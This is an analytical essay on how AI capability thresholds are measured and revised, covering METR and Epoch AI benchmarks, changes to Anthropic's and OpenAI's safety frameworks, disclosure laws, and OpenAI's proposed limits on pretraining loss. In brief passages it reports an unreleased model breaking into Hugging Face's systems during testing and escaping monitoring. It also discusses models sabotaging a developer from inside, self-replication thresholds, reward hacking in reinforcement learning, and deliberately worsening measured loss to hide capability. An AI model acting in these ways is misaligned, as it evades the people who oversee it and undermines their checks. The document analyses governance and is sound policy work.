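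A law that named the January edition would have avoided later changes to the task set only briefly. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In November, METR released a new set of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, but most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Paying experts to spend weeks on test tasks is expensive, so the legal meaning of a longer horizon would depend increasingly on METR's judgment.

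### FrontierMath and the capabilities index

Epoch AI revised its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, on June 12, 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338 of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%. Under a law with a 50% threshold, the model would have become subject to regulation, but the corrections can hardly explain the whole increase. A score of 35% on 50 problems is about 17 or 18 right answers, and 72.5% on 43 is about 31. The increase is at least 13 answers, and Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems. Different test settings or a fresh run may account for part of the difference. Before adopting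 a new edition, an agency would need to run the same models on both editions under the same conditions.

Combining many tests reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these values together from the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks. To fix the scale, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 when it launched the index in 2025.

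The index can outlast any single benchmark, because Epoch AI can add harder tests as old ones saturate. But each addition changes the estimates, so a model's index score can change even if nobody retests it. A model at 149 might pass 150 because Epoch AI added a benchmark that the model happened to do well on. A law could reduce this problem by setting its threshold at one of the index's two fixed points, although Epoch AI would still choose the benchmarks. A threshold of 150 would mean "as capable as GPT-5", much like the equivalence clause in the early version of SB 1047, but with a published method for applying it.

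### Independence without a mandate

METR and Epoch AI have been open about their revisions. METR published its old and new estimates side by side with the data, and Epoch AI kept the first version of FrontierMath available. Both made their revisions without waiting for a committee to agree that something was wrong. In practice, outsiders can check their work more easily than the drafts of a European standards committee.

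Benchmark maintainers are only partly independent of AI companies. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of its role only after OpenAI announced a high score in December 2024. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. A company that disliked a revision could withhold access to its unreleased models. Maintainers also choose what to measure. In August 2026, METR's list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR told readers not to treat the list as complete. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and a small charity has no duty to test every model that a law might cover.

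Standards bodies and benchmark maintainers would face more pressure than they do now if their metrics were written into law. American financial regulators relied on private credit ratings from the 1970s, for example by letting brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Bond issuers paid the rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act then required federal agencies to remove their rules' reliance on ratings.

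The licensed auditors in recent federal bills could face a similar conflict. Under the Great American AI Act draft, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, large developers would have to hire one within a year and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate, and would have to describe its methods. Since the draft doesn't say which tests determine adequacy, auditors would partly choose the metrics themselves, and two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

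Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees such variety as an advantage. Ball argues that government regulators and traditional standards bodies are too slow, and proposes letting several licensed private bodies compete on their methods. Developers who chose to take part would receive protection from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Competition could well produce better tests, but it would also let a developer look for the body whose tests its models pass most easily. Ball recognizes this danger and tries to limit it through government oversight. An agency could assign auditors to developers at random and pay them from a common fee, which would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

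An agency that sets a legal threshold should name a fixed edition of a measure and pay the maintainer to keep running it. When the maintainer issues a new edition, the agency could require scores on both editions for every model near the threshold, then adopt the new edition and a matching threshold in one public decision. METR or Epoch AI could still correct errors the same day for everyone else. The law would lag by a few months, and an agency that disliked the new scores could delay longer, so the statute should set a deadline for the agency's decision.

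## AI companies revising their own thresholds

Frontier AI companies revise their own rules far more often than legislatures revise theirs. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and reached the ninth version in July 2026. The EU kept its threshold at 10^25 throughout. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

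In these documents a company describes dangerous capabilities, mostly in words, and the safeguards it intends to have in place once a model has them. The company also runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and loses money if that decision delays a release. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules", and called for public standards instead.

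### Who approves a change

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), apparently still the latest, took effect on July 8. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint part of its board but cannot veto a change. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log, but it does not have to give advance notice or invite comments.

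The board approves the wording of the policy, while the officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. They need approval from the board and the trustees only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic can therefore change how it interprets a threshold without going to the board, and this can have the same effect as an amendment.

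Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company is now rewriting, sets out the rules for changing its thresholds. A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the decision and can act without waiting for the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI published version 2 and its reasons for the changes on the same day.

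Neither procedure gives anyone outside the company a vote. An agency that loosened a metric would have to answer objections in public and perhaps in court, but a company only has to persuade its own directors. The arrangement does let companies fix errors quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected a badly worded threshold within weeks of a reader pointing out the problem.

The staff who maintain a framework can also lose influence without any change to its text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

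### What the companies have changed

The table lists the main changes since the first frameworks appeared. Anthropic has published regular risk reports on its models since February 2026. It explained that year's new thresholds in the August *Risk Report* (2026).

| Date and company | Change | Effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Surviving and copying itself without human help no longer triggers stronger safeguards for a model, only more testing | Looser | One week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
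| October 2024, Anthropic | New threshold for AI that greatly advances AI research | Tighter | Same |
| October 2024, Anthropic | Flexible testing replaces fixed tests; longer interval between tests | Looser | Same |
| March 2025, Anthropic | New threshold for helping state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two | Tighter, partly reorganized | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Two risk levels replace four | Reorganized | One day before o3 and o4-mini |
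| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion removed; clause on rivals added | Looser | Same |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers most threats from insiders | Looser | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Safeguards for future models no longer promised regardless of rivals; risk reports added | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 |
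| April 2026, Anthropic | AI research threshold clarified | Looser than one reading of the old text | Same month as Claude Mythos Preview |
| May 2026, Anthropic | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons rewritten | Mixed | Before the August risk report |
| July 2026, Anthropic | AI research threshold excludes cases where progress is not accelerating | Looser, or a clarification | Before the August risk report |
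| August 2026, OpenAI | Stricter monitoring and security; rewrite announced | Tighter so far | 16 days before GPT-6 Astra |

Critics say the companies tend to change their thresholds when those thresholds start to constrain them. The companies reply that the early thresholds were guesses, and that a company will eventually abandon a policy it cannot correct. Both explanations fit some of the changes.

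### Rules that nobody had tried

The first year of Anthropic's policy supports much of the companies' reply. Anthropic had set a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. In 2024 it explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought those capabilities, at the level it first considered, required the next set of safeguards. If a model reached the old threshold, Anthropic would now run more tests and prepare safeguards faster. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research, because such models could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances in AI and might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

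Anthropic also reviewed its compliance and published four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its autonomy tests, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests.
- In one area of risk it did not design its tests to show the required safety margin, which was supposed to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better training methods.

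For three of these, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had done. It extended the interval to six months, clarified that staff could change the tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. For the remaining one, it began tracking the gaps in its tests.

The reasons were mostly sound. Teams had rushed their tests to meet the three-month deadline, and nobody could calculate a sixfold margin with confidence. The three-day delay was also trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. But a company that relaxes each rule it breaks will always appear to comply, and outsiders could judge these cases only because Anthropic had described them.

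The move away from fixed tests mattered more than the deadline. Anthropic would now make a general case that a model was far enough below each threshold, using whatever evidence it considered best. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Public benchmarks have saturated quickly, which supports that argument. The drawback was that staff now chose the measurements, although the thresholds stayed in the public text.

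### Persuasion and the rivals clause

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place. It rated several models, including GPT-4.5, medium for persuasion, so a model rated high would have needed safeguards that lowered its rating to medium or below before release.

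The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept only the "High" and "Critical" levels and tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the new version as having a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The company now reserved the framework for severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It held that persuasion did not meet its criteria and said it would address it through its usage policies and misuse investigations.

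In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that many problems with persuasion need a society-wide response, but did not think that excused OpenAI. The old critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, so the category's extreme end seems to belong in the framework even if ordinary political advertising does not.

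OpenAI dropped the category one day before a major release, removing a limit that might have applied later. There is no public evidence that a model was about to reach the high level at the time. The change was convenient for OpenAI, but that does not show that convenience was the reason for it.

About a year after OpenAI chose to remove the category, a public rule led the company to bring back a similar one. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. Its risk tiers include harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code of practice requires signatories to assess.

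The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

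The clause works like a relative threshold for safeguards, in which the least careful developer sets the minimum. This is partly reasonable, because OpenAI's restrictions protect people less if a rival offers the same dangerous help without them. But loosening OpenAI's restrictions too would still add risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the added risk was meaningful. The public acknowledgment is the best part because it would at least alert outsiders. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far.

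Not every critic thought the rewrite was worse overall. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article on an AI safety forum, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to AI systems that act against OpenAI's wishes inside the company. Its main complaint was that OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

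### Insiders at Anthropic

Anthropic's change of May 14, 2025 is the critics' strongest example. The company was about to release Claude Opus 4, the first model it would place under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These included a security standard against theft of the model's weights. The only insiders the standard had not required Anthropic to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy extended this exception to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else.

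Anthropic left the threshold unchanged but narrowed the standard that applied to models reaching it. Eight days later, it released Opus 4 under that standard.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons threat it was considering involved many people using a model without safeguards. Those people were more likely to bypass the safeguards than to steal the model, so the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. Second, the main danger behind its AI research threshold was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which generally does not require theft.

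The first reason is weaker than it looks. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw it. Having few possible thieves makes the theft less likely but doesn't reduce the damage. Anthropic's current industry-wide recommendations do cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access, but only for far more capable models.

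The timing alone is weaker evidence than critics suggest. Anthropic released models on six dates in 2025, so a change made on a random day that year had about a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release. But Opus 4 was the first model to need the standard, and the chance of falling in the eight days before its release was only about 2%. The timing could still be innocent, because people often discover what a rule demands only when they prepare to apply it. Even so, Anthropic found the standard too broad just when meeting it would have been a burden.

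### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, of February 24, 2026, withdrew that commitment in its general form. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

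Anthropic cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace and the careful one loses influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The original policy allowed for revision, including if rivals did not make similar commitments, so the company had not promised to leave it unchanged.

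The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. When the evidence is unclear, neither commitment takes effect, and the company decides for itself whether to delay.

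The timing of the rewrite partly supports the critics. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, which covered models able to fully automate entry-level research work. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic therefore dropped its commitment to pause at a time when it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold.

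Anthropic became more open in exchange. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must say when it considers the absolute risk from its models significant, even if rivals' models add to the danger. At least 200 employees must receive each report in full. Anthropic also sets public safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, when its automated search for ways around its biological weapons safeguards matched the outside researchers in its reward program.

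These disclosures are useful, and a company can keep a commitment to publish more easily than a commitment to stop. But they constrain the company less, because a missing safeguard, which was a reason to stop under the old policy, is now something to explain in the next report.

### Measuring automated research

The threshold for AI research is the hardest to define, and Anthropic has redefined it twice since the rewrite. It also defines the "highly capable" models that trigger the commitments to delay. In addition, it determines when a risk report must have outside review, but only if the published report leaves out important information.

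A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. In February, Anthropic described this acceleration as compressing two years of progress into one. That could mean either that researchers had become twice as productive or that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, and in April Anthropic chose the second meaning.

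The choice makes a large difference, as Anthropic's own example shows. In it, compute normally grows threefold a year and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Two years of that progress in one year would be 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If AI doubled the pace of improvement in training methods while compute still grew threefold, effective compute would grow 27-fold (3 × 9), which is only one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold without extra compute, methods would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their usual pace. Doubling researchers' productivity could fall well short of that.

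The new wording is clearer and easier to test. Anthropic said on its website that the April revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's change log records "some substantive changes" to the threshold. The log is more accurate, because a model that doubled researchers' productivity could have crossed the threshold on one reading of the February text and would not cross it now.

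In July, Anthropic settled another question the same way. Suppose progress would have slowed to a third of its normal pace without AI, but AI research tools tripled it. Overall progress would stay at its normal pace, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of this.

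That is a fair definition of runaway progress but a poor trigger for outside review. If models tripled the speed of a company's research, the company would have good reason to want an independent check, whatever the overall trend. Anthropic reduced this problem in April 2026 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relies on a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing. At least part of the policy could therefore still be triggered after the revisions.

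The May 2026 change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify. In 2025, Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The current text covers a model that could stand in for one of the world's few hundred specialists able to design a new biological or chemical weapon. Standing in for an expert takes more capability than giving substantial help, but the new threshold applies to smaller groups, such as a well-funded team of recent PhDs, which makes it easier to meet in that respect.

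Anthropic also fixed the point of comparison for this threshold as what the team could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Otherwise, a company could argue that each new model adds little to the previous one, and a series of small steps could reach a very dangerous capability without any single model crossing the threshold.

### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

The clearest evidence against the critics is that OpenAI's framework in August 2026 defined the critical level for cybersecurity in largely the same terms as in 2023. A model would reach that level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

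OpenAI had not specified in advance which safeguards would be enough at the critical level. Under the 2025 framework, it would halt further development of a critical model until it had specified them. It therefore had to write the standard while it was deciding whether one of its models had reached the threshold.

OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The need for these requirements was already clear because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

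On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. New automated monitors checked every token a model produced, using about 20% as much compute as the activity they checked. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework and involve outside organizations.

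On September 1, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

In this episode, OpenAI applied the old wording, announced its doubts before it was certain, and accepted a delay. It could have argued that Astra's targets were not well enough defended, or that a person had helped too much. The episode shows that companies do not always raise a threshold when a model approaches it.

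The threshold delayed Astra's release only briefly. OpenAI wrote the safeguards, judged them adequate and published its final rating only two days before the public could use the model. Government agencies and safety organizations were to test Astra, but independent researchers without early access had almost no time to challenge OpenAI's conclusion.

The timing of OpenAI's decision to rewrite the framework also fits both explanations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching critical levels that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put more weight on OpenAI's failure to monitor the escaped model, whose abilities the company had underestimated. Both are good reasons to revise a framework written before such models existed.

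So far OpenAI has tightened its practice ahead of its written framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections that begin while a model is still in research. The company does not appear to have published the new framework yet. When it does, the most useful check will be whether Astra would still count as critical. If OpenAI moved the critical level above its existing models, it could release similar ones under lighter requirements, and the critics would have a much stronger case.

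### Where companies tighten and where they loosen

The companies have mostly added new thresholds far above what their models could do and relaxed requirements that were about to apply. The thresholds Anthropic added on AI research and state weapons programs required little of it at the time. When it narrowed its security standard and ended its general commitment to pause, it removed obligations that it faced or could expect to face soon. The main exception is OpenAI's response to Astra, in which OpenAI tightened its requirements for a model it was about to sell.

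This pattern doesn't prove bad faith. A company learns most about a rule when it has to apply it, so honest corrections would also cluster around the rules that are starting to constrain the company. But honest corrections should sometimes make those rules stricter. Anthropic's change log has few examples of this apart from rules on disclosure and review, which suggests that the burden of complying has influenced its corrections, even though many of its individual reasons are good.

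### Laws that require companies to publish changes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still loosen a threshold, but it breaks the law if it leaves the old one on its website and doesn't follow it.

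New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, follows the same model and adds independent audits. Both set penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The draft Great American AI Act would put the 30-day rule into federal law.

The EU code of practice gives a regulator earlier notice. Companies that sign it must send each updated framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. They must also keep a change log explaining how and why they changed it. The AI Office does not approve updates in advance, but the Commission could challenge a company whose new framework left systemic risks too high, because it can enforce the AI Act's duty to reduce them. No American state office has comparable power over a framework's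 content.

Under the California rule, a company can change its framework and release a model before anyone outside the company hears of the change. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning the public about it. A company on the same schedule that secretly loosened its framework on August 7 and released a model on September 3 could have waited until September 6 to publish the change. It would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model, which might have revealed the change, but by then people would already have been using the model.

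A company can also keep some of its thresholds outside the document that the law covers. Anthropic says it handles requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. When OpenAI announced its governance framework, it likewise said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law (OpenAI, 2026). A company can probably weaken a stricter threshold that appears only in its voluntary policy without being legally required to publish the change. Anthropic promises to publish every change to its voluntary policy, but it could amend that promise too.

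The duty to publish also depends on the company's own judgment of whether a change is material. The law sets no standard for how good the justification must be, so Anthropic's short explanation of the insider change in May 2025 would probably have been enough. If a company only changes how it interprets the words "dramatic acceleration", it may not need to amend the framework.

Penalties for ignoring a framework may encourage companies to write vague thresholds, because it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to act on "significant" risk than a promise to act when a model scores 60% on a named test. Auditors could reduce this problem by comparing each year's wording and test results with the previous year's and reporting which models would have faced stricter safeguards under the old text.

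Legislatures could also require a company to give notice before loosening its framework, but let it tighten the framework immediately. Under a 30-day notice rule, Anthropic would have had to announce its narrower security standard by April 22, 2025 or release Claude Opus 4 under the broader one. Outsiders could not have blocked the change, but they would have had a month to find the weakness in the argument about insiders while Anthropic could still respond.

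## Limits that AI companies would set together

In November 2026, OpenAI asked the other leading AI companies to agree on limits that none of their models would cross, and proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. It did not say where the first limit should be or who could change it later. Twelve days later, before anyone had settled who would be in charge of the metric, Anthropic published its own loss figures and several reasons not to rely on loss alone.

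### What OpenAI proposed

On November 22, Pachocki called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies would then agree on the next limit and the milestone required to cross it. *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they would also check each other's safety claims.

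Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found since February 2026, but in almost three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025. The companies therefore cannot be sure how long they have to negotiate.

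OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* followed on November 30. In it, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

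The missing parts would determine how strict the agreement was. It may still be reasonable to leave them open in a first proposal, and OpenAI researchers told critics that they had not proposed a specific rule.

### Why two companies' figures don't match

Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 characters. Company A's software divides the text into 250 tokens and Company B's into 350. The models predict the passage equally well, with a total loss of 190 each. Company A reports 190 / 250 = 0.76, and Company B reports 190 / 350 = 0.54. If the limit required companies to stop once loss fell below 0.70, only Company B would have to stop.

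Anthropic would be in Company B's position. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a direct comparison would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Both companies can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters, and both then report 0.19.

The test text is a bigger problem because each company measures loss on its own private code, and repetitive code is easier to predict. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Even the slopes need a correction for token length. In the example, an improvement that lowers Company A's figure by 0.06 lowers Company B's by only 0.043.

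A common test text would solve this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could make one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The text would have to stay secret, because a company that knew it could train its model to predict it badly in order to appear to comply with a limit on loss. Companies normally have the opposite incentive, which is to train on test questions to raise their scores.

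The text would also need replacing from time to time, because later models would be trained on material that discussed or copied it. Each replacement would change every model's figure. When the companies are arguing over differences of 0.02, whoever chose the new text could move a model across the limit without changing the number in the agreement.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table lists the figures oaoage reports from his reply, next to the scores on Epoch AI's public index.

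| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

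The two indexes agree closely, so Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's private scores. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores about 18 points higher than GPT-4o. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the gap equals more than a year of progress, with almost no change in loss. If the companies had set a limit of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it and o3 would not have, even though o3 is more capable.

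The same figures also partly support Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has both the lower loss and the higher score. Loss seems to follow capability fairly well among models with similar later training. It fails as a measure when developers change that training, as they have since late 2024. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness in the original post, along with the difficulty of comparing companies.

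Training compute, the metric in most of the laws, may now be working less well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, in many cases far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If his figure covers everything that California's SB 53 counts, the law does not treat them as frontier models. The case for finding a better metric is therefore strong, even if loss is not the right replacement.

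### Ways to raise the loss

A company close to the limit would want its loss to look higher. Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its measured loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Whenever a Z came next in the test text, the model would assign it a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite.

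A less obvious version changes the model very little. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.69 and the limit is 0.70. If the developer trains the model to do much worse on one token in a thousand, adding 20 to the loss each time, the average rises by 0.02 to 0.71, which is on the permitted side of the limit. Customers may never notice if the affected token is a rare symbol.

An auditor who saw the loss for every token would find this trick quickly. Larsen and colleagues would also have auditors read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They are more worried about changes with a plausible purpose. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, divide text into tokens in an unusual way, or add data that happens to raise the loss. Whoever decided whether each of these was gaming or ordinary research would in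 effect be defining the metric.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get good results in ways its developers did not intend. A limit meant to give people time to improve monitoring could therefore encourage training that makes monitoring harder.

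Kaplan proposed using several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies and other independent testers would help check these measures. Anthropic had already published some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

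Several measures would describe a model much better than loss alone and would be harder for a company to game, but they would also create more decisions that someone could revise. Adding a measure can only tighten the agreement if a company must stop when its model crosses any one limit, and can only loosen it if the company must stop only after its model crosses all of them. A company could support "multiple measures" in public and then negotiate for the version that left its own models unrestricted.

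### How fast a limit on loss would go out of date

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue if pretraining loss stopped falling. The sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on recent text, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted an equation:

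index score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The yearly gain for models with the same loss, c, was 6.9 points on Epoch AI's index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have continued at constant loss. If the result holds more widely, a limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress.

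Ivanov got similar results whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects only a growing emphasis on code. But 19 models are a small sample, and Ivanov is not sure the result applies to closed models. Under a real limit, companies would move money from pretraining to later training, and progress at constant loss would probably speed up. But open models are trained partly on the output of stronger closed ones, so some of the 6.9 points may depend on pretraining progress in the closed models, which a limit would slow.

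Even the central estimate is a serious problem for a fixed limit, because after two years models at the same loss would score about 14 points higher, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1. To keep capability constant, the companies would have to tighten the limit regularly by requiring a higher loss. Altman and Brockman describe limits that loosen, but an agreement that allowed only loosening would become weaker over time even if nobody ever loosened the limit.

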